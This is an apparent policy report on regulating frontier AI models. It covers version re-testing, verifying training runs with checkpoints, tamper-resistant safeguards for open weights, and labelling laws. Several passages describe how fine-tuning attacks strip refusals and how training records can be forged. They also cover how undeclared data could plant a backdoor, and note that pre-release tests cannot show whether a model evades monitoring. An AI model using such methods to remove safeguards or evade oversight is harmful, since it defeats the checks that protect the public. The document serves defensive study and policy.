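No single update raised the score by more than two points. The rule catches version 1.4 because it compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with its immediate predecessor. The computation trigger would not have fired until the next update. It mainly covers abilities that no short test measures.

If the biology test had 500 questions and the company ran it once on each version, chance alone would cause a false alarm, a rise of more than five points between two equally able versions, about one time in 20. Running the test several times would make false alarms less common. The rule would also have let the flattering GPT-4o update through unless the tests had included one for flattery. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. A full assessment of every update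 would have been a heavy burden, but a few hours of automated tests would not.

A milder rule would let the developer release the model but label the evidence from pre-release tests as provisional. LMArena now marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. It still lets developers test several variants privately. A safety regulator could likewise treat every pre-release result as provisional until someone had confirmed it on the released model. That would work for a hosted model, but for open weights the confirmation would come after publication.

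Testers need to keep their access after launch to confirm their results on the released model, and the European code of practice already requires this access. SecureBio showed its value when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after the limited release. The model answered 99% of safe requests correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI also kept testing during the preview, reproducing and fixing jailbreaks as people reported them and then retesting.

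Testers with continuing access can catch unannounced updates and weakened filters. They cannot see what a company uses internally, and if they connect through the company's servers, they cannot be sure that they get the same configuration as other customers. Access also does not make them independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It also wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

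### Regulating the developer or the model

All these remedies require someone to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should avoid this question by regulating companies instead of models. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and add software to them. A strict definition of a new model would require disclosures for every minor tweak, while a looser one could easily miss important changes.

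Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was "training, storing, or deploying". Between disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to substantially increase ability or risk. Under such a law, it would not matter whether OpenAI's earlier checkpoint counted as the same model as the released o3, since both would be covered.

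The paper also makes other arguments against rules triggered by a model's properties. Training computation has become a worse guide to ability, because models such as o1 improve when they spend more computation on each answer. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. And if a dangerous ability triggers the law, companies have a reason not to look for it. The last argument also applies to capability triggers for re-testing. The Curlew rule partly avoids this problem by requiring the short tests for every change to the weights, though the company would still have a reason to choose easy ones.

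Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They respond that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that evasion would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good solution if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, such as a start-up that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model and spends far less than $1 billion.

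The question of versions also comes back, because the company has to compare the model before and after a decision, on some test and with some margin, to know whether the decision brings a "substantial" gain in ability. The paper accepts that measurement remains hard, but argues that at least nothing then depends on a definition of "model". That is an advantage for reports about a company's overall risk, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether anyone has tested the version it is using, or a regulator deciding whether a particular file is safe to publish.

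The two approaches can work together. A company's size can determine whether it has duties, and the version tested can determine what a test result covers. Anthropic already issues a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models.

Near-identical models are hard to regulate under any arrangement. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but let customers do different things, so a regulator could count them as one model or two. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix, 19 days after the card came out. Casper and colleagues note that two models fine-tuned from the same base often, but not always, behave alike, and that testing both in full may be redundant. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" but leave the details to others. One workable rule would require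 a full assessment of the family's most capable member and short tests of the rest, with a full assessment for any that differed by more than a set margin. A company could still define its families too broadly, so the regulator would need the power to reject a grouping.

### Tests that the law forbids

Some tests are illegal to run. In Britain it is a crime to create sexual images of children, including realistic artificial ones, so a developer that tested whether its image generator could produce them risked committing the offence. It could train the model to refuse and filter the training data, but it could not lawfully check that the measures worked.

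In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability under controlled conditions. They could then test a model before release, when the developer can still retrain it, instead of after the images have begun to circulate.

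The exemption has to be narrow, since a broad one would give offenders an excuse. But if an authorisation covered only a named version, developers would need a new one to re-test after every update to the weights, and would be tempted to rely on the old result instead. Authorising a particular team, facility and purpose across successive versions of a developer's models would avoid this without letting more people handle the material.

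## Keeping checkpoints to prove how a model was trained

Testing the released version shows what a model can do, but a regulator may also need to know how the developer made it. The American and European thresholds depend on how much computation went into training, and some safety measures depend on what the developer left out of the training data. Regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of both. Since 2023 researchers have been working on stronger evidence, in which the developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of the training run, and an inspector reruns parts of the run to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

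### Shavit's inspection scheme

Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and to check that other countries were following theirs. The scheme has five steps:

1. Software built into each AI chip records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments.
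2. The developer keeps a training record with the data, settings, checkpoints and optimiser values.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which snapshot, from which declared training run, produced each fingerprint.
5. On a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the inspectors check that the recorded run really produces those snapshots. Outside the cluster they see only fingerprints.

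Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. If a secret training run used 2% of a country's chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time. This assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody can tamper with the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

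Shavit left the fifth step largely unsolved. A dishonest developer could write a false record that appears to lead to the right weights, and the checks available in 2023 were rules of thumb that weren't guaranteed to catch it. Honest records are also hard to verify, because rerunning the same training on the same data usually gives slightly different weights.

### Reruns, memory tests and forgeries

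*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this last step. Its most reliable check is to rerun part of the training. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that the developer declared for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because reruns vary, the inspector allows a small difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector can check only a few segments this way.

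The inspector can check the rest with a test that takes less compute. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has not seen, and the effect then fades. The inspector can take 1% of the data declared for a segment and measure how well the checkpoints before and after the segment predict those passages. If the predictions do not suddenly improve between the two checkpoints, the model probably did not train on that data at that point.

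A careful forger might instead invent a run that really would end at the final weights. The forger could claim that training started from weights very close to the final ones, or create artificial data that push the weights in the right direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes both completely, so the forger cannot adjust the data until the result fits.

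They tried several forgeries on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, saving 18 checkpoints along the way.

| Forgery | Do the tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's earlier data | Yes. The weights jump at the join, and the model does not remember the earlier data |
| Hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between | Yes. The invented checkpoints show no memory of the declared data |
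| Skip 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Yes. The memory test flags the segment, and a rerun can confirm it |
| Add a lot of undeclared data to one segment | The memory test misses it, but the weights move unusually far and a rerun exposes it |
| Add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments | No, unless the inspector happens to rerun one of them |
| Make small edits directly to the weights | No |

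The last two rows matter most for security, because a developer or a dishonest employee needs only a little data to plant a backdoor. The method is much better at checking how much training took place and roughly what data went into it. Excluding the reruns, the new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as training.

The memory effect became clearer in larger models, up to the largest size tested, a billion weights, which is encouraging. But the method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data as it learns, so nobody can specify the data in advance. Inspectors would also need access to the developer's weights, data and code, and hardware able to repeat the run.

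### Fixing the record before the inspector chooses

An earlier method, proof-of-learning, also had developers save checkpoints so that someone else could rerun parts of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers forged such records with less computation than honest training requires. One defence is to make the developer submit fingerprints of the whole record before learning which parts the inspector will rerun, so that it cannot change the record afterwards.

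*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to companies that fine-tune models for customers. The system seals the records, chooses training steps at random and reruns them from the nearest saved checkpoint. In the paper's example of a 200-step run, an inspector who checks ten random steps has a 5% chance of finding a false step if there is only one, a 23% chance if there are five and a 41% chance if there are ten. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against one small change.

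Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a false step by checking more of the steps that looked unusual. For two kinds of cheating, they calculated how many steps an inspector would have to choose for a 90% chance of including a false one, then timed audits of that size on an honest run. An audit meant to catch a provider secretly changing how far some steps move the weights took 49% less time than plain random sampling in one setting and 67% less in another. Skipped steps rarely looked unusual, and when none did, an audit meant to catch them took 38% longer than random sampling. The calculations relied on knowing where the cheating was, which a real inspector would not know. The system does not try to catch harmful data that the provider has openly declared.

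In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check a training run while it is happening. Their software records a small mathematical summary of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The method caught added data that Choi and colleagues' memory test missed.

If every replay of a false update exposes it, a developer that cheats on 100 updates has a 37% chance of escaping, and one that cheats on 500 has less than a 1% chance. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run. A developer that put all its undeclared data into one update would usually escape the replays, though a single update may not change the model much. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's machines, which Liu and Sharma assume the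 developer cannot copy or alter. That protection may be enough for a research leaderboard, but a government would want more against a company with a great deal at stake.

### Why reruns do not match

Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the hardware. The rounding differences are tiny, but training carries them forward from one step to the next.

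*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that avoids the problem. The company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every calculation. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and get exactly the same numbers. No single volunteer could repeat all 80,957 steps, so the plan is for many people to check a few each.

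With exact matches, inspectors don't need a tolerance in which a forger could hide small changes. But training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly because of this, the team trained their model on a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo 2 model, and their model did worse on most tests. A fivefold slowdown would be unacceptable for a training run that costs $100 million.

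The overhead is much lower if the run has to be repeatable only on the developer's own hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate it at 1.6% to 8.2% in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), based on tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. In their design, the developer does the rerun and gives the inspector a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. Devices on the cluster's network record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot simply invent a run.

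No working version of this design exists yet. The paper estimates that one is about three years away and lists 13 open problems. The repeatable settings available now would cut communication speed by 64% to 89% for one common way of dividing a large model among chips. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and include many of the largest models.

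A more limited proof would certify a model's result instead of its whole training history. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for these proofs does not grow with the length of training. The developer must commit to the model before seeing the inputs, because otherwise it could train the model to pass. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several certification schemes and found that most either did not specify when the auditor reveals the inputs or assumed that the developer's data or model could be trusted.

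The other option is to accept small differences, as Choi and colleagues do. *OVIG* (2026) also does this, setting the limit by experiment. The inspector then has to decide what a larger difference means. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking compliance with agreements between rival countries, notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the inspector's software. If the two sides have not agreed in advance how to investigate a mismatch, a cheater can blame the equipment, and an honest developer may be falsely accused.

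### The cost of storage

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes if the developer stores each weight with 16 bits (2 bytes). A training checkpoint also stores two optimiser values for each weight. If all three numbers use 32 bits (12 bytes per weight), one checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes and 100 take up 1,200 terabytes. OPEN-1B used 16 bits for the weights and 32 for the optimiser values, which saves a sixth of the space. The random seeds and the position in the training data add almost nothing.

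The table prices these files at $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what the large cloud companies charged for ordinary storage in 2025.

| What the developer keeps | One copy | 100 copies | Yearly cost of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, 16 bits | 2 TB | 200 TB | $48,000 |
| Training state, as stored for OPEN-1B | 10 TB | 1,000 TB | $240,000 |
| Training state, all at 32 bits | 12 TB | 1,200 TB | $288,000 |

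The cheapest archive storage, which can take many hours to return a file, cost about $1 per terabyte per month, or $14,400 a year for the last row. Large customers negotiate their own prices, and prices may have risen since, but even at three times the rate the last row would cost less than $900,000 a year. In the one published estimate for a frontier model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 100 snapshots of the weights of a 405-billion-weight model would take up 81 terabytes and cost less than 0.1% of a $100 million training run. At the same cost per terabyte, 1,200 terabytes would cost less than $1.5 million.

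Reruns cost much more than storage. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one segment uses 1% of the original computation, or about $1 million for the $100 million run, which is enough to pay for more than three years of storage. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints would cut the cost of each rerun to about $100,000, but storage would rise to 12,000 terabytes, or $240,000 a month. If the inspector finished within three months, the savings on the first rerun would exceed the cost of the extra storage. Each rerun would cover less of the training, though, so the inspector would need more reruns to find cheating confined to a short period.

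Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the computation the inspector must do. The developer could repeat one segment on its own cluster while saving checkpoints much more often, and the inspector could then rerun a small part of that segment. In a 90-day run with 100 checkpoints, each segment lasts about 22 hours. If the developer divided one into 100 parts, the inspector would need to repeat only about 13 minutes of training on the same hardware.

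### Theft and unsafe early versions

The strongest objection to keeping checkpoints is the risk of theft. A thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights to run the model, and these fit on one hard drive. Theft of the full training state would be worse, because a rival could continue training from it. Under the European code of practice, a company required to keep old checkpoints would also have to guard them for longer.

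Old checkpoints can also be more dangerous than the released model. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining may have much of the final model's knowledge without its training to refuse harmful requests, and the filters on the company's servers would not apply to a stolen copy. Checkpoints from the first weeks are less dangerous because they are much less capable. Security should therefore be tightest for late checkpoints made before safety training and for any helpful-only versions.

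After training, the developer can move the checkpoints to drives or tapes with no network connection and require two people to be present to access them. Inspections are rare enough that slow access does not matter. These measures do not protect the most recent checkpoints during training, which must stay online so that the run can restart after a failure, but developers already face that risk.

Under the working draft on rival countries, developers would send fingerprints of every checkpoint to an independent body and keep the files on their own premises, so inspectors would not need their own copies. Inspectors would choose samples at random, and the checks would take place in a sealed facility on those premises. According to the draft, the system would probably be politically acceptable only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

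A developer could reduce the risk of theft by keeping only the fingerprints of most checkpoints. Inspectors could then rerun any part of the training only if the run is exactly repeatable. If it is, the developer can keep a few full checkpoints, recreate the others when an inspector asks, and use the fingerprints to confirm that the recreated files match the originals. Recreating them uses computation and requires the original data and software.

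*SciCheck* limits storage differently, by reducing each pass through the data to a single fingerprint and keeping only the segments chosen for checking. This is enough to confirm soon after a run ends that the model was trained as claimed, but it would not help an investigator who wanted to examine a different segment after an accident two years later.

A retention rule could therefore have two steps. The developer would keep all the checkpoints until the inspector had chosen and checked a sample, then delete all but the released weights and the training state from the end of each main training stage. For a model with one trillion weights and five training stages, these would take up 62 terabytes and cost about $15,000 a year to store at the earlier price. Investigators could still rerun the tests on the released version and train again from the end of any stage, as long as the developer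 also kept the data and code. The rule would need an exception for when a court or regulator has ordered the developer to erase the model.

### Publishing a small model instead

Outside researchers could also study a smaller relative of the model. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any company releasing a frontier model also publish a small one with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The company would train the small model on the same data and then, by distillation, on the large model's answers. It would have to publish the small model's weights under an open licence within one to three months of the large model's launch, after checking that they did not help people misuse the large model. Regulators could fine companies that failed to comply or suspend their future releases.

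The case for this depends on whether safety methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers developed a steering vector that suppressed a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights. When they transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to less than 5%. In another experiment, steering vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights worked on a model with 8 billion.

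These results are promising, but both experiments transferred adjustments only to models with up to eight times as many weights as the ones they came from. Under the proposal, the large model could have 20 to 200 times as many weights as the published one. Even if the safety methods transferred, tests on the small model would probably understate what the large one could do. For example, testing a model too weak to find software flaws cannot show whether a model 100 times its size can find them.

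The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put the total at $92,759 for a small model with 8 billion weights, including 5,700 hours of chip time to train it. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, standard software would need about 4,700 chip-hours to train their 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens. A model five times that size, trained on ten times as much text, would need roughly 235,000 chip-hours, which would cost nearly $3 million at the proposal's price of about $12 an hour. That is about 30 times the published estimate, though still small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

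The small model would give many more people something to study without exposing the large model's weights. But the proposal does not require it until after the large model's launch, so it would not help a regulator decide whether to allow the launch. Outsiders also could not tell from the small model whether the company had used the same data for both. An inspector would need both models' training records to check that.

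## Changing a model before its weights are published

A training record can show how a developer made a model, but anyone who downloads the published weights can change the model afterwards. Some researchers and policy groups therefore want developers to build protections into the weights before publishing them. The four main methods are leaving hazardous material out of the training data, removing hazardous knowledge after training, training the model to resist later fine-tuning, and making it put hidden marks in its outputs.

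Of the four methods, only hidden marks are already compulsory in the United States, under a California law on AI-generated images, video and audio. None of the American or European laws described so far requires the other three. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on advanced open models, urges developers to build safeguards into the model and to treat this as part of being open, but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. The recommendations from Concordia AI and Z.AI are also voluntary. China's filtering standard, which mainly targets political and social content, is formally voluntary as well. In Congress, Gottheimer's bill could make changes to models compulsory through the NSA's recommendations, but press accounts of the bill mention none of these methods.

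### Leaving the knowledge out

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data from which a filter had removed text about dangerous biology.

The filter first searched for keywords such as "pathogen" and passed every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 91% of the data. The strict version deleted the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

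The researchers tested the models on biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still did poorly on the test. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

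The attack used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $400 even at the $12 per chip-hour assumed in the proposal for small "analog" models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good data is harder to get, since the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

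Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. A second safeguard, applied after training, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as an open problem. It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model. But human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models.

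Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise facts than for changing general behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model needs specific documents to learn how to grow a virus, but it can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, almost anywhere in its training data.

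A filter can also make no measurable difference. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI reused the weapons filters from an earlier model and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. OpenAI and O'Brien's team both filtered their data, but only O'Brien's team ended up with models that lacked the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove.

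### Removing knowledge and resisting fine-tuning

Removing knowledge from a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one. In one common method, called circuit breaking, the developer fine-tunes the model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity while ordinary topics leave it unchanged. In *Deep Ignorance*, this worked about as well as filtering the pretraining data, but only until somebody fine-tuned the model, probably because most such methods only suppress what the model learned in pretraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes the same about current safeguards for open models, after testing them with attacks that need no further training.

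Tamper-resistant training tries to make the suppression last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard and then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model.
2. Measure how much of the forbidden ability comes back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less.

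The developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise *a* · *H*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* · *R*(*θ*). The term attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack, *H* is the average harm that the attacks recover, and *R* is the loss of ordinary ability. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between safety and usefulness.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, some lasting hundreds of steps, and found it far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards. They suggested that such methods could become a valuable tool for regulators. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on TAR and a similar defence, and found that changing the random seed, the software or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

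Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in larger tests. In *TamperBench*, they ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models with up to about 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. In smaller trials with just 64 harmful examples, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

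TAR lowered the worst score of a Llama model by 0.12, but it also made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions. Before any attack, the TAR version answered about 18% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these failures. They reviewed 15 recent defences and found that each protects against a limited kind of attack, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. The developer has to choose which attack to defend against before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to keep training. They applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three speeds, for three passes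 through 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

The defences had some success. One kept harmfulness low throughout in one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. The defences also often delayed the attacker, which may help against casual misuse.

These two studies mainly tested whether models keep refusing, so they do not contradict the findings on filtered data. They also measured resistance to fine-tuning, which may be too narrow a standard. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three small open models including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without changing the weights, and with fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. Newer research is more ambitious. *Preemptive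 LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training on unrelated data, while keeping it useful for everything else.

### Testing the worst version

A developer can also attack its own model before release and use the result to decide whether to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues did this for the larger gpt-oss model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is of little use if an attacker starts by removing the refusals.

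The study assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker, using its own best training methods. Further training brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. The company then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

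The biology version improved a good deal, but it scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model. The cyber version barely improved, and neither it nor o3 completed an attack on simulated networks without hints.

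OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for both kinds of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

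This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it can only show that one team failed to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better, including more varied data, better tools, and further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the released weights. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison may understate what those models could do.

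Part of OpenAI's case was that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do, but Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone. If a rule let each new model score three points above the best open model on a test of weapons knowledge, ten releases could raise the best open model's score by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. A safe limit therefore also has to include an absolute level.

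Few other developers seem to have done comparable work by then. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models ran rigorous safety evaluations.

### Hidden labels in California

California's AI Transparency Act is an example of a compulsory change. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it was originally due to apply from 1 January 2026. An amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), moved the date to 2 August 2026, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms that the first duties began that day. The title of the California State Senate's page, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, therefore gives a date one day too early. The page also quotes the chairs of a European working group, who said that the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content align with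 California's.

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden label in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard origin data in the content they distribute |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other capture devices | Let buyers of new devices add a hidden label |

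A provider may not have to change its model's weights to comply, because separate software can add the label after the model makes the picture. That works well for a hosted model, but if the provider publishes the weights, anyone who runs them can leave out the labelling software. A developer could instead try to train the model to mark its own pictures, but later fine-tuning might weaken the mark.

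The law deals with this through licences. According to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, a provider that learns a licensee has modified its system to remove the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation. Revocation is a real threat to a business customer, but a provider often doesn't know who has downloaded its weights, and revoking a licence does not delete the file.

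According to Recording Law, sites that host AI systems must also comply from January 2027. LexBlog describes the amendment as covering those who distribute the source code of generative AI systems. A hosting site could refuse versions without the labelling, though copies would remain elsewhere. The one-million-user threshold also works poorly for open models, because a developer cannot count the people who run copies on their own machines.

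The law shows that a legislature can require a technical feature before it works perfectly. A labeling rule that sometimes fails may still be worth having, because a missing label on a picture does limited damage. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept in a rule meant to limit knowledge of biological weapons.

### Three rules a legislature could write

A legislature that wanted to go further could require a particular method, require a model to withstand an attack of a stated size, or require only a test.

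A rule that names a method is the easiest to write. The law could require developers to filter biological weapons material out of their training data, and an inspector could check the training records to confirm that they did. Filtering would take little computation. But gpt-oss shows that a developer could comply by using a filter that achieves nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how much knowledge of biological weapons remains in the model after filtering. It would then be regulating the result and would hardly need to name the method. A method written into a statute may also be out of date before the law takes effect.

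A more objective-sounding rule could require a model to withstand an attack of a stated size, for example by still refusing harmful requests after 1,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues' results show the weakness of such a rule, since an attacker who needs 2,000 steps can run 2,000. If the test is public, the developer can also train the model against that exact attack. A model can even pass by becoming useless, so the rule would need to limit lost ability too.

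For now, the bigger difficulty is that almost no model would pass. If the law set the limit at 0.3 on TamperBench's scale and required testing with the attacks that Hossain and colleagues ran, all 21 models would fail. Many would fail despite being too weak to help anyone do serious harm, because the scale mainly measures how readily and convincingly a model answers. The rule would amount to a ban on publishing chat models, whatever their abilities.

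A rule that requires only a test avoids these problems and is closest to what developers already know how to do. OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss could serve as the template, with independent testers doing the fine-tuning. But the developer could still publish the weights whatever the result, and the test could be expensive for small companies if the law required an attack as large as OpenAI's.

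The most defensible rule would combine parts of the last two. Independent testers would fine-tune a copy of the model within a stated budget, and the developer could publish the weights only if the copy stayed below an absolute level of dangerous ability. The developer could pass by filtering its data, by using some method nobody has invented yet, or because its model was too weak to be dangerous. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the danger itself. The combined rule would still depend on the testers' skill, and a better attack could appear a year after release.

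### The dispute over open weights

The argument about such rules became a public dispute between companies in July 2026. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared open models with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs much of the internet and many US military systems. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions", Fortune (2026) reported. Many of them publish open models, host them or sell the hardware that runs them.

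Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later, denying critics' claims that the company wanted to ban open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he called for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on training models on rivals' outputs, and compulsory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Quartz (2026) reported that less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if regulation slowed its open competitors.

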